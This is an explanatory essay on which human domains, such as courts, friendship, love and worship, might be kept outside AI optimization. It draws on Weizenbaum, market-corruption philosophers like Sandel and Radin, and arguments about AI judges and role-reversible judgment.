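# Domains of human life that should be kept outside AI optimization

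## What it would mean to keep a domain out of AI optimization

A domain is a part of life with its own purposes and norms, such as the courts, elections, family life or worship. Some people argue that societies should keep artificial intelligence out of parts of these domains, even where AI would do the work well. The argument is about fifty years old in computer science, and some laws now apply it, including the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. People who make the argument do not all want the same rule. Some may object to software that sentences defendants but accept chatbots that comfort lonely people, and others may take the opposite view.

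### Optimization, objectives and proxies

Optimization means searching for the action that scores highest on an objective, which is a goal written so that a computer can score outcomes against it. Much of what people care about is hard to measure directly, so an objective usually relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the real concern, as clicks stand in for interest.

Consider a dating app whose owner sets it to maximize time spent in the app. The software controls which profile a user sees next, when a notification arrives, and whether a match appears tonight or on Thursday. It tries variations on different users, records the minutes that follow, and shifts toward whatever raised them. Minutes are a fair proxy at first, since people who dislike an app close it. But suppose (the figures are invented) that under one way of ranking profiles 30 users in 100 find a partner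 within a month and delete the app, and the average user spends ten hours on it. Under another ranking only 10 in 100 find a partner, and the average user spends 25 hours. The software will settle on the second ranking, and nobody at the company need have wished for lonelier customers. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that people turn into a target tends to stop being a good measure. (Researchers have since worked out mathematically when the damage is mild and when it is severe.)

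The dating service's owner could fix a bad proxy by changing the objective, say to the number of couples still together after a year. That would not satisfy someone who thinks no company should optimize courtship for a score at all. This second objection leads to an exclusion, a rule that nobody may use AI for a given function in a domain, however well the AI performs. The rule applies only to that function. A courthouse could still use AI to transcribe hearings, even if no AI system were allowed to optimize how cases are decided.

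### Four things an exclusion can forbid

A rule that keeps AI out of a domain can forbid it from making decisions, such as issuing a verdict, or from steering people, as campaign software does when it picks the message most likely to sway each voter. It can also forbid AI from standing in for a person, as a chatbot partner or priest does, or from measuring and predicting people, as software does when it scores emotion from a face.

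Lists of things AI should not do tend to mix these four functions. One example is *10 Things You Should Not Do with AI (At Least For Now)* (2020) by Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center. It includes setting the length of a convicted person's sentence (deciding), finding a new best friend (standing in) and identifying emotion from facial expressions (measuring). Each item calls for a different rule, as becomes clear in a single domain that involves all four functions, such as the courts.

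| Function | What a ban would stop in court | What the same ban would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Software that enters a verdict, fixes a sentence or grants bail | A risk score that the judge reads before ruling on bail |
| Steering | Software that fits a lawyer's arguments to whatever has swayed this judge before | Software that searches case law |
| Standing in | A chatbot that acts as defense counsel, or an avatar that speaks for a dead victim at sentencing | Software that drafts a filing for a human lawyer to check and sign |
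| Measuring or predicting | Scores for the risk of reoffending; software that reads a witness's face for signs of lying | Software that rules on a parking fine from undisputed facts |

"No AI in courts" could mean any row of this table, or all of them. The legal essay *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges* (1977) addresses the first row. It describes a hypothetical computer programmed with all the relevant constitutions, statutes and judicial decisions. A rule against that computer would not help a defendant jailed because of a risk score.

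The rows also overlap. If a judge detains everyone who scores above a cut-off and releases everyone below it, the score is deciding the cases, whatever the law calls it. A ban on deciding may therefore change little unless something also limits measuring. But a ban on measuring would harm some defendants, because a low score can help free people whom a judge would have detained on instinct. A rule addressed to judges would also miss steering entirely, because the lawyers use the steering software and the judge does not.

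### Exclusion and human oversight

Human oversight is a weaker rule than exclusion because it permits the use of AI as long as a person reviews the output or can overrule it. Proposals that sound like exclusion often only require oversight. An essay in The Conversation, written while the EU AI Act was still a draft, called for "AI-free sanctuaries" but explained that this meant stronger regulation, not prohibition. The essay's provisional articles included a right to opt out of AI in sensitive areas without economic or social penalty, and a right to have a human make the final determination. The essay also called for some outright bans, for example on facial analysis in job interviews.

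How well oversight protects people depends on what the reviewer does. A clerk who approves a hundred recommendations an hour and a judge who works through each file afresh both count as a "human in the loop". Raicu put that problem last on the list, saying that people should not allow AI to decide what the phrase means. Excluding AI from a domain removes the reliance on a reviewer's diligence, because there is no AI output to approve. It also gives up the machine's help in every case, including those where the machine would have caught a human mistake.

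### Principled and provisional exclusions

A principled exclusion keeps AI out of a domain even if it is better than people at the task, while a provisional one keeps it out only until it is good enough. Raicu's "At Least For Now" marks that list as provisional. The essay in The Conversation also gave a provisional reason for prohibiting AI-powered search engines, that the technology was not ready. The simplest way to tell the two kinds of exclusion apart is to ask a supporter what evidence would end the ban. Someone with a provisional view should be able to answer, ideally with an error rate and who would check it. Without such a threshold, a provisional ban can become permanent through neglect or be dropped after the first impressive demonstration.

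As long as AI performs worse than people, supporters of provisional and principled exclusions back the same rule, and nobody has to say which view they hold. They disagree once the system performs better. Suppose that judges get 20 bail decisions in 100 wrong and a system gets 15 wrong (again, invented figures). Supporters of a provisional exclusion now have a reason to lift it, while supporters of a principled one have to accept five extra errors in every 100 cases and explain what justifies them. Each further advance in AI weakens the provisional case and makes the principled one harder to defend, because the number of extra errors grows. If the system improves until it gets only five decisions wrong, that number rises to 15.

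### Weizenbaum's argument

The question in its modern form goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how the program scanned each typed sentence for keywords, ranked them, and applied a rule that turned the sentence into a reply. A remark about "everybody" could produce the question "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program's most famous script, DOCTOR, parodied a type of psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words. ELIZA did not understand what people typed, and Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly they became emotionally involved with it.

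Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might even get some of them right, but held that people ought not to give computers such tasks. One reason was principled. Computers would reach their answers "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation*, 2024). The same page of the book also gave a provisional reason, which Berry quotes at greater length. Since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The principled reason would still apply even if someone built a wise machine and the provisional one lapsed.

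Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied having set any limit on how intelligent a computer could become. His objection to the machine's "bases" was that a computer learns about the world through experiences unlike a person's, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. His book also distinguished deciding, which a program can do, from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, choosing comes from judgment and can take in emotions and other things outside mathematics.

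Weizenbaum argued at greatest length for keeping computers out of psychotherapy. He argued that surgeons have to treat a patient as an object while they cut, but that the patient must never be led to see himself as one, and that therapy by computer would necessarily teach him to do so. McCarthy, a founder of AI research at Stanford, had asked what could be wrong with computer therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in the process.

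Another reason concerned responsibility. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) contrasted programs based on explicit theories with the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. A user who doubted a result from Dendral, a chemistry program, or Mathlab, a mathematics program, could dispute the theory behind it. The targeting systems were patchworks, built over years by teams who had mostly moved on by the time anyone used those systems. Nobody could state their rules or dared to change them. "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says,'" Weizenbaum wrote. This reason applies to fewer cases than the others, because it does not cover a program that people understand and whose output is the responsibility of a named official.

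In a passage from the book quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, Weizenbaum also warns that a computer can become so enmeshed in a structure that removing it would fatally impair the whole, which means that introducing one may be irreversible. If he is right, "try it and see" is a poor policy even for people who hold only a provisional view.

These concerns led Weizenbaum to identify two kinds of application to avoid. The first covered projects that amount to an attack on life itself, or that put a computer in the place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". The second covered projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. The education writer Stephen Downes gives Weizenbaum's examples as coupling an animal's brain to a computer for the first kind and automatic speech recognition for the second. Weizenbaum expected governments to use speech recognition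 to listen in on telephone calls. Speech recognition has not lasted as an example of something to avoid, and a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *And finally …*, includes the reply "Sorry Joe, AI is out there".

Colleagues replied within months. Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to two premises: that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems. Buchanan countered the first with the example of voting, where treating people as anonymous units is desirable. Buchanan also objected that the book's conclusion, taken to the extreme, would mean preferring the worst human decision maker to the best program, and that almost any research worth applying would have side effects nobody can foresee. Buchanan preferred what amounts to human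 oversight, in which a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and stays able and willing to override them.

In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) called work on a computer psychotherapist premature, but asked whether it would be immoral if its makers tested the program for efficacy and side effects, as medicine does. On lobotomy, McCarthy answered that an operation that destroys essential parts of a personality is not a cure. On this view, measuring outcomes properly would remove the objection. This does not fully answer Weizenbaum, who thought that part of the damage would be to a whole culture's image of what a human being is. A trial that compares treated patients with untreated ones would not detect that. It is hard to say what would, and without such a test nobody can show that the harm is absent either.

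In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, written at MIT's AI laboratory, Benjamin Kuipers (1976) agreed with Weizenbaum that computers should not be judges or psychiatrists, but for a different reason. Kuipers argued that these professionals need to share much of the culture of the people they serve, and that an intelligent computer would inevitably lack this shared culture. Kuipers called this a technical judgment rather than a moral one, but it could still hold for a long time if the cultural gap is as inevitable as Kuipers believed.

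Weizenbaum never proposed a law. He said, as Downes quotes him, that his judgments about what to avoid had "no moral force except on myself", and in his book he urged readers to find the courage to say no when an inner voice told them an act was wrong. Buchanan replied that other people cannot know what someone's conscience tells him, so they do not necessarily feel safer knowing he has consulted it. A programmer can turn down a job on private conviction alone, but a rule that binds every court or every maker of chatbots needs reasons that people without that conviction can examine.

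## The argument that some goods are spoiled by optimization

Weizenbaum left it to each person's conscience to decide what to keep from computers. Philosophers who write about markets have tried to give public reasons for similar limits on what people should buy and sell. Their best-known argument is that paying for some goods spoils them. A computer can optimize without selling anything, so parts of that argument need new support before they apply to AI.

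### What money should not buy

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that each kind of social good has its own rule of distribution, based on what the good means to the people who share it. Medical care should follow need, for example, and punishment should follow guilt. Walzer did not object to inequality within a sphere. A persuasive politician may fairly hold more power than other citizens, but may not use it to get a better hospital bed. Walzer wrote that to convert one good into another is "to invade the sphere where another company of men and women properly rules" (quoted in the blog post *Spheres of Justice #3*, 2019). Money converts into other goods very easily, so every society blocks some exchanges. Walzer's list of blocked exchanges includes the sale of votes, verdicts, prizes, love and friendship.

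Walzer's theory ties justice to the shared meanings of goods, and people may disagree about those meanings or change their minds. In *Money and Complex Equality*, Waldron (1995) argued that Walzer had misunderstood how money affects these meanings, and that people should re-examine them.

In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued that selling certain things is wrong because of what it does to people. Some possessions are replaceable, while others are part of who someone is. Radin pointed out that insurance money can make up for a wedding ring stolen from a jeweler, but perhaps not for one stolen from a wearer who loves it. She counted religion, family, love and friendship among the things that can be integral to the self, and thought that ideally people could give such things away but not sell them. In her view, even talking about them in terms of price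 does harm, because people who learn to see their own qualities as tradable become estranged from them.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that goods differ in how people should value them, as well as in how much. People use tools, honor heroes and love their children, and finding something useful, however useful it is, is not the same as loving it. According to *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a Pomona College course outline, she went on to argue that distributing some things through a market can make it impossible to value them in other ways. Her example was paid surrogacy. The contract requires a woman to repress any love she feels for the child, although pregnancy properly promotes that bond.

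In *What Money Can't Buy*, Michael Sandel (1998) separated two objections that critics of markets often treat as one. The first is unfairness, which Sandel then called coercion. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed a starving family has not freely agreed, and fairer conditions would remove the objection. The second is corruption, which applies even when rich and equal people trade willingly. *Review of Michael Sandel's What money can't buy* (Wells, 2014) quotes Sandel's definition, which says that people corrupt a good when they value it in a lower way than is appropriate.

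In a 2012 essay for Boston Review, Sandel compared goods that a sale damages to different degrees. A hired friend is not a friend, because the payment dissolves the friendship. A bought kidney works as well as a donated one, so anyone who objects to the sale has to explain what the sale degrades. A wedding toast falls between the two. One website sold toasts for $149, written from a questionnaire and delivered within three business days. Such a toast might move the couple to tears, but it would probably mean less to them once they learned it was bought.

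Sandel also offered evidence that money can drive out other motives. In 1993, economists asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss mountain village, whether they would accept a nuclear waste site, and 51 percent said yes. When the economists added a yearly payment, support fell to 25 percent, and offers as high as $8,700 per person did not raise it. Of those who rejected the money, 83 percent said they could not be bribed. This was a hypothetical offer in one village, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar result from actual behavior. When a day-care center fined parents for coming late, more of them came late, because they saw the fine as a price. However, *Giving Economists Their Due*, an economist's reply to Sandel in Boston Review, points out that movements for religious tolerance and gender equality have flourished in market societies.

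### From selling to optimizing

The corruption argument against markets can take the form of five steps:

1. Some goods consist partly of the attitudes and norms of the people who share in them. Friendship, for example, includes caring about the friend for the friend's own sake.
2. To buy or sell such a good is to value it in a different way, as something people can swap for anything else of equal price.
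3. This way of valuing tends to displace the attitudes and norms that make up the good.
4. When that happens, people lose the good or keep only a lesser version of it, however fair the bargain was.
5. So people have a moral reason not to buy or sell such goods.

The AI version of the argument replaces "buy or sell" in steps 2 and 5 with "let an AI system optimize". This change does not affect steps 1 and 4, because they concern the good itself and what happens once the attitudes associated with it are gone, whatever the cause. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about markets, so they need separate arguments for AI.

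Step 2 is easier to support. Sandel said that every corruption argument depends on denying that all goods translate without loss into a single measure. An optimizer needs such a measure to rank outcomes. Suppose an assistant manages someone's friendships, and its objective gives three points for each unit of honesty and one for each unit of enjoyment. The assistant will give up a unit of honesty whenever that brings more than three extra units of enjoyment. The objective sets an exchange rate between the two, as prices do, without involving money. Jonker discusses a claim by the philosopher Booth that anyone who accepts a market price for a good also accepts that the good can be compared in this way. The same seems true of anyone who accepts the assistant's score.

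Some recent work on AI makes a similar point without starting from markets. According to *Culture in the Code* (2026), AI inherited optimization from control theory, the study of how to find the best solution under constraints, as in missile guidance. The mathematics brought with it a specific view of what values are, which many Confucian, Ubuntu and Indigenous traditions would not recognize.

Designers can work around the problem by making honesty a fixed limit that no amount of enjoyment can outweigh, or by writing a richer objective. Qizilbash (2018), in *The market, utilitarianism and the corruption argument*, replied to Anderson and Sandel that economists can define welfare by informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. The economist John Harsanyi included mutual love and true friendship among these wants. An objective based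 on such preferences would count the friendship itself as well as the pleasure it gives. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar proposal, "thick models of value" for both AI and institutions. *Value Entanglement* (2026), which cites Anderson, finds that some current language models conflate different kinds of good. Better models could correct this, but the objection to scoring friendship at all would remain.

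Step 3 is harder to support. The Swiss villagers knew about the payment and took offense at it, while users of a dating app rarely see its objective. People cannot be insulted by an objective they do not notice, so findings about money are weak evidence about what AI displaces. A hidden objective could do other damage, because people cannot refuse steering they are unaware of, but that is an objection to manipulation and applies equally to an app that sells shoes.

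Money and AI also differ in a way that strengthens the case against AI. Money changes a person's motive for acting, whereas AI can replace the person. A paid companion may still come to like the client, but a chatbot may have no attitude toward the client at all. Where AI stands in for a person, the argument can therefore rest on step 1, without evidence that one motive drove out another.

Walzer's theory covers fewer uses of AI than Sandel's does. Software that directs care to the sickest patients follows medicine's own rule, so it does not impose a rule from another sphere. Under Walzer's theory, a dating app that keeps its customers single to increase revenue is wrong, but only until its owner corrects the objective. Sandel discussed AI in the Center for Humane Technology's *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (2025), but his subject there was the dignity of work.

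### Friendship and love

In Sventek's *Valerie Tiberius on AI and Friendship*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius describes an ideal friendship as close and enjoyable, with shared activities and each friend caring about the other for the other's own sake. AI can enter such a relationship by writing one friend's messages, introducing the friends, or being one of them.

A man might ask an AI system to write an apology to his partner after a quarrel. The economist Gregory Mankiw, whom Sandel discusses, explained gifts as signals: choosing a good one takes time and effort, so it conveys the giver's love. On that account, an apology written by AI signals little because it takes little effort, and the partner can look for evidence that takes more, such as whether he gets up with the baby. Sandel called this view "strangely wooden" and described love as a way of being with and responding to another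 person. On Sandel's account, the apology fails if the man never thinks about what he did, but it may still succeed if he is writing in a second language and works on the draft until it expresses what he means.

Neither account rules out AI help in itself. Optimization becomes a problem when the software picks the wording most likely to win quick forgiveness. The man may be entirely sincere, but the apology is now designed to get a particular reaction from his partner, who may be responding more to the wording than to him.

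A matchmaking system acts before a relationship begins. Two people whom an algorithm introduces can love each other as much as two who met on a train, just as a kidney works even if it was bought. If the system corrupts anything, it corrupts courtship. Radin warned that describing people in market terms turns unique individuals into interchangeable units, and a service that ranks candidates by height, income and predicted reply rate may teach its users to see each other that way. This is plausible, but someone would have to measure whether users' habits change, and families compared suitors' incomes long before computers did.

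A chatbot partner comes closest to Sandel's hired friend. If it does not care about its user, the two are not friends on Tiberius's definition, however good the conversation feels. Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reports that Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with technology, advised drawing a hard line at AI that promises to be a good friend. A user who believes that promise is paying for something the product does not provide. Baggot notes that companies design systems such as Replika to create artificial intimacy, and that in May 2025 Mark Zuckerberg presented AI companions as a key part of the solution to a shortage of close friends, though not as a complete replacement for people.

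This objection depends on a fact that could change, which is that machines do not care about people. If a future system did care, supporters of the objection would have to drop it or find another ground for it. Even if no machine ever cares, the objection shows only that the user does not get friendship from the chatbot. A novel is not a friend either, and few people think that novels spoil friendship.

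The claim that chatbots spoil friendship requires evidence that they change how people treat each other. WORLD's *Falling in love with AI?* suggests they could, because other people's annoying quirks force us to mature and a companion that hardly ever argues gives no practice at living with such quirks. Trials of companion chatbots can test parts of this prediction. The effect may differ between users, since a person with no close friends has less to lose and perhaps something to gain.

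### Worship

Religions prohibited certain exchanges long before political philosophers named the practice. Christians call the sale of church offices and sacraments "simony", after Simon Magus, who in the Book of Acts offers the apostles money for the power to confer the Holy Spirit. Walzer devoted a chapter to divine grace. How far AI threatens worship depends on whether a practice needs a speaker who believes the words, and whether it needs one whom others can hold to account.

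The worshipper is the speaker who matters in prayer. Believers who recite a psalm they did not write are still praying if they mean it, and the same holds for words a chatbot suggests. A program that recited prayers while its owner slept would leave out the person whose belief matters, at least where people understand prayer as addressing God. Buddhists who use prayer wheels might judge the program differently. Optimization poses a separate danger, the one Anderson described. An app that rewards daily streaks may lead its users to value the streak more than the prayer.

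Confession depends more on the listener, although not always on the listener's beliefs. Around the year 400, Augustine argued against the Donatists, a rival church in North Africa, that a sacrament is valid even if the minister is unworthy. On this view, a priest's office matters more than his sincerity. By the church's own rules, a machine cannot absolve anyone because it is not ordained. Many Protestants confess directly to God, so a chatbot would not replace a listener they needed.

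The philosophical case for a human listener is stronger where confession means admitting a wrong to another member of the community. That person can be shocked, can keep the secret even when doing so is hard, and can ask next month whether the penitent has made amends. A chatbot could send a reminder, but it does not live alongside the penitent and has no standing to reproach anyone. Insisting on a human listener could also leave some wrongs unconfessed, because some people may tell a machine what they would never tell a neighbor.

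Preaching combines teaching with witness. A congregation that wants to know what a Greek word meant can judge the explanation on its merits, and AI may well give a better one than the minister. A preacher who says that faith carried her through the death of her child offers her own life as evidence. The same statement is false if a program makes it about itself. The speaker's belief is part of the good in witness, as step 1 requires, but much less so in teaching.

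A minister who reads an AI-written sermon aloud falls somewhere between these cases. In 1547 the Church of England issued a book of homilies for clergy to read aloud, because many could not be trusted to preach their own. The words were borrowed, but a known person answered for them. That could also be true of an AI-written sermon if the minister has studied it and agrees with it. It would be less true if the software had tuned the sermon to raise donations, and a human preacher who did the same would deserve the same criticism.

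### Replies to the argument

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that "If you may do it for free, you may do it for money," a slogan quoted in *Revisiting the Moral Limits of Markets*. On their view, any wrong lies in how people conduct the exchange. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they accept regulation that protects third parties or prevents exploitation. Some critics reply that selling certain things expresses the wrong attitude even when nobody suffers. In *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski (2015) answer that what money expresses is a contingent social fact. They argue that a culture that sees a useful market as insulting has a reason to change the meaning it gives to such sales.

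This reply works well for AI-written messages. People may stop minding them, as they stopped minding typed letters, and until then senders can be open about using AI. But Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, accepts that the symbolism of markets is contingent and matters less than their benefits, and still holds that some transactions embody a wrong attitude, whatever they symbolize. *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended* bases the objection on what goods mean rather than what markets mean. That version is easier to apply to AI, because friendship means the same thing whether money or software threatens it.

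Debra Satz, another philosopher of markets, agrees with Sandel that markets shape culture but thinks the corruption argument offers little guidance on where to allow them. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, Satz argues that whether people sell a thing does not determine how they value it, except for a few goods, such as friendship, that a sale destroys. This leaves the corruption argument with only those few goods to protect.

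Brennan and Jaworski's slogan is also weaker when applied to AI. "If you may do it yourself, you may have AI do it" fails when doing it yourself is the point, as in visiting a sick friend. Their approach can fix a dishonest message or a badly designed dating app, but if a chatbot cannot care about the person talking to it, conducting the conversation differently will not give that person a partner who does.

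Even people who accept this argument may deny that the state should act on it. Citizens disagree about love and faith, and liberals hold that the government should not enforce one side's view. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) applies the liberal view of marriage to an extreme case, marriage to an AI. If individual preference and happiness decide whom a person may marry, it is hard to explain why the partner must be human, although almost no society has recognized marriage to anything else.

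Sandel conceded part of the liberal objection, agreeing that the law should not necessarily ban a sale just because it is wrong, since a ban may do more harm than good. He also admitted that it is hard to say where the standard for valuing a good comes from. If the right way to value friendship is whatever a society currently believes, the standard will change as AI companions spread, and nobody can use it to criticize them. If the standard comes from the essence of friendship, someone has to explain how they know that essence. Sandel proposed comparing cases and revising intuitions in response. This can change minds, but it is a weak basis for a law that binds people who compared the same cases and disagreed.

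Anderson (1993), in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, concluded that a liberal commitment to freedom justifies stricter limits on markets than liberals had recognized. She understood freedom as access to a wide range of significant options for expressing different ways of valuing things. If a market removes some of those options, limiting it can make people freer.

Her reply works only if the two versions of a good cannot coexist. Radin called this assumption the domino theory, and wanted people to test it case by case. She observed that many people value their homes and work for more than money, although both have a market price. One person's chatbot partner does not prevent anyone else from marrying. Marriage could become harder to find if enough people stopped looking for human partners, but a supporter of exclusion would need evidence that this is happening.

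Radin also worried that a ban may benefit people comfortable enough to worry about the general quality of life, while poorer people lose an option they needed. A ban on companion chatbots would likewise affect people with full social lives the least. Her compromise for prostitution, "incomplete commodification", would decriminalize the sale of sex but prohibit pimping, recruitment and probably advertising. A similar compromise for AI would permit chatbot partners but forbid companies to optimize them for the time or money users spend on them. Liberals would have less reason to object to such a rule because it enforces no view of what love is.

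The last reply is that people had help with love and worship long before AI. Matchmakers arranged marriages for centuries, and worshippers have long used prayer books. In 1741 the novelist Samuel Richardson published a manual of model letters, some of them about courtship, for readers to adapt. If such help did not spoil love or worship, AI's help cannot be wrong merely because it is help. This rules out a blanket exclusion, but it does not justify everything AI can do. Richardson never found out whether a suitor's letter had worked, and could not revise it for the woman who had received it. A village matchmaker did learn from her results and wanted her fee, but the families knew her and could blame her for a bad match. An AI system that drafts one letter and stops is much like Richardson's manual, but one that keeps adjusting its messages until the recipient gives in has no counterpart among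 letter manuals or prayer books.

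## The argument that judgment on a person must come from a person

The corruption argument is strongest for goods such as friendship, which consist partly of how people feel about each other. It applies less easily to verdicts, because a judge who feels nothing for a defendant can still convict the right person. Weizenbaum thought computers should not judge people even when they got the answer right, but he did not explain what a defendant would lose in that case. Several philosophers and lawyers have since tried to explain it.

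### The equal-accuracy test

If an AI judge reached the same verdicts and sentences as the best human judges, was no more biased than they are, and explained itself as clearly, anyone who still objected to it would have to be relying on something other than its performance. Many familiar objections would not apply to such a judge. For example, if a risk score repeats the prejudices in old arrest records, that is a good reason to reject the score but not this judge.

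The "equal accuracy" test is easier to apply to questions of fact than to sentencing. New evidence may settle years later whether the accused fired the gun, but no discovery could show that seven years was the right sentence. In sentencing, equal accuracy can only mean agreement with judges whom people already trust.

The economist Daniel Susskind's "moral limits" on automation exclude machines from some tasks on principle. He distinguishes these limits from preferences, such as the preference for watching humans play chess. He points out that a moral limit is secure only if it holds regardless of results. If results count for anything, those of a good enough machine will eventually outweigh the reasons for keeping a person. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a similar rule, which first excludes any use of AI that violates minimum rights and then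 compares performance only among the remaining uses. However, the rule does not establish that being judged by a human is one of those rights.

### What a defendant is owed

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that the imagined judge would fail to respect the people it sentenced. She draws on recognition respect, which Stephen Darwall described as the respect people are due simply because they are moral agents. When a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of it, which means endorsing the decision for this particular defendant while knowing what it will do to the defendant's life. Software can calculate a life sentence but cannot endorse it in this sense, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. Using the same software on everybody would treat defendants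 alike, but it would not give any of them recognition respect.

The duty falls on particular people, such as judges, who already owe something to the defendants in front of them, and doctors, who owe something to their patients. Susienka argues that when a machine decides in their place, someone with a duty has failed to perform it, even if the result is correct. Her argument is not about who should take the blame when a machine makes a mistake.

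One premise of this argument is that machines cannot bear the weight of judging a person, and that could change. Susienka doubts that it will soon, and adds that even a machine able to bear the weight would lack the obligations that people have to one another. The premise that human judges feel this weight is easier to challenge. A judge who sentences forty people before lunch may not feel it for any of them. If recognition requires the feeling, those defendants may not have received it either, and the argument counts against hurried human judging as well as AI. Its supporters could instead require only that a judge be capable of feeling the weight and that others can reproach the judge for not feeling it. Even a tired judge meets that standard, but it gives the defendant less, and some people facing prison might give it up for a small gain in accuracy.

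Susienka also objects that software judges a person by facts about "people like me in certain limited respects", such as a zip code. This point is weaker, since human judges generalize too. A judge who refuses bail because the defendant has no fixed address is relying on what other people without addresses have done. The defendant can explain why she is different, but the imagined AI judge could consider the same explanation.

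Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a sentence with a diagnosis. Cancer patients want the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a program makes it. A convicted person loses something when sentenced by a robot judge, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's would have been. Part of the loss is reciprocity among fellow citizens, which Tasioulas considers central to the rule of law. Human judges live under the same law they apply to others. Tasioulas also doubts that a machine, whose reasoning is so unlike a person's, could give a defendant intelligible reasons for a prison sentence. Progress in AI threatens this second point more than the first. Language models already write fluent reasons, although these may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and human judges cannot always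 account for their intuitions either. If we assume that the machine's explanations are as good as a judge's, the argument rests only on reciprocity and the solidarity that goes with it.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be subject to judgment themselves, a property they call role-reversibility. In a remark for science fiction enthusiasts, they add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror who could one day be the defendant judges with the thought "there but for the grace of god", and the verdict becomes an act of self-rule. The criminal jury is their model, although they do not claim that juries arose for this reason.

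In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The equal-accuracy test challenges this claim. An AI judge that matches the best human judges will give a light sentence wherever they would have shown mercy, and the prisoner will go home on the same day. If mercy is still missing, it must consist of more than the shorter sentence. Perhaps it requires someone who had the right to punish, was moved by the defendant's situation and held back. That is a reasonable account of mercy, and it resembles the earlier point that friendship needs a friend who cares. Still, many prisoners would prefer a lenient machine to a severe judge capable of mercy.

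Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. One plausible end is restraint. Human judges may be harsh toward people unlike themselves, and knowing that they could be judged too discourages this. Software has no social class to favor, and the legislators who approve it remain subject to its verdicts. Role-reversibility could therefore be necessary only for human judges. This reply fails if judgment by one's equals is valuable in itself, so the two sides would have to settle whether it is.

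The reversal may also be unlikely in practice. A wealthy judge will probably never be charged with stealing food, yet few people think that only the poor should try the poor. "Could stand in the dock" must therefore mean that the same law applies to the judge, however unlikely the charge. Judges can easily meet that requirement, but it gives them less reason to sympathize with the defendant than a real chance of facing the same charge would.

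### Responsibility and control over standards

Other arguments concern everyone who lives under the standards a court applies, more than the defendant. In a talk abstract, *What Machine’s Shouldn’t Do*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2022) argues that machines should produce only descriptive outputs, not evaluative ones, because they cannot be morally accountable. "The driver's blood alcohol was 0.09 percent" is descriptive, while "the driver deserves prison" is evaluative.

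The abstract on the website of the research cluster Science of Intelligence gives two further reasons. People can check a description against the world, but they cannot establish that a machine's evaluations are any good. Evaluative words also express how the world ought to be, so people who let a machine apply them lose control over what counts as "dangerous" or "deserving". The article *What machines shouldn't do* concludes that people must decide which outputs are suitable for a machine before they work out how to keep control of it.

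On this view, nobody can run the equal-accuracy test properly, because nobody can verify that a criminal sentence is good. A court could give the same hundred cases to the software and to a group of respected judges, but a close match would show only that the software agrees with those judges. People revise their views about punishment, so a system that perfectly copied today's best judges would also copy decisions that later judges would come to regret.

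Susienka makes a related argument about the people who stop judging. Those who must impose a punishment have to keep asking whether the law behind it is right, and sometimes they refuse to impose it, as jurors do when they acquit someone they believe broke an unjust law. Susienka borrows the term "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey for citizens' sense that they help shape their society. People who hand over their hardest decisions may lose that sense and the ability to make such decisions. This prediction about habits depends on scale. A court that automated one case in a hundred would probably not cause much of this harm, though Susienka thinks that even a single case does some.

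These points do not rule out a person taking responsibility for an AI judge's sentences. A ministry could name an official to answer for every sentence, as the head of a laboratory answers for its blood tests. Susienka responds by citing the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people supervising automated systems may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for systems they only partly control. That would describe an official who answers for ten thousand sentences without having considered any of them. Having the official read every file would avoid this problem, but the software would then save little time.

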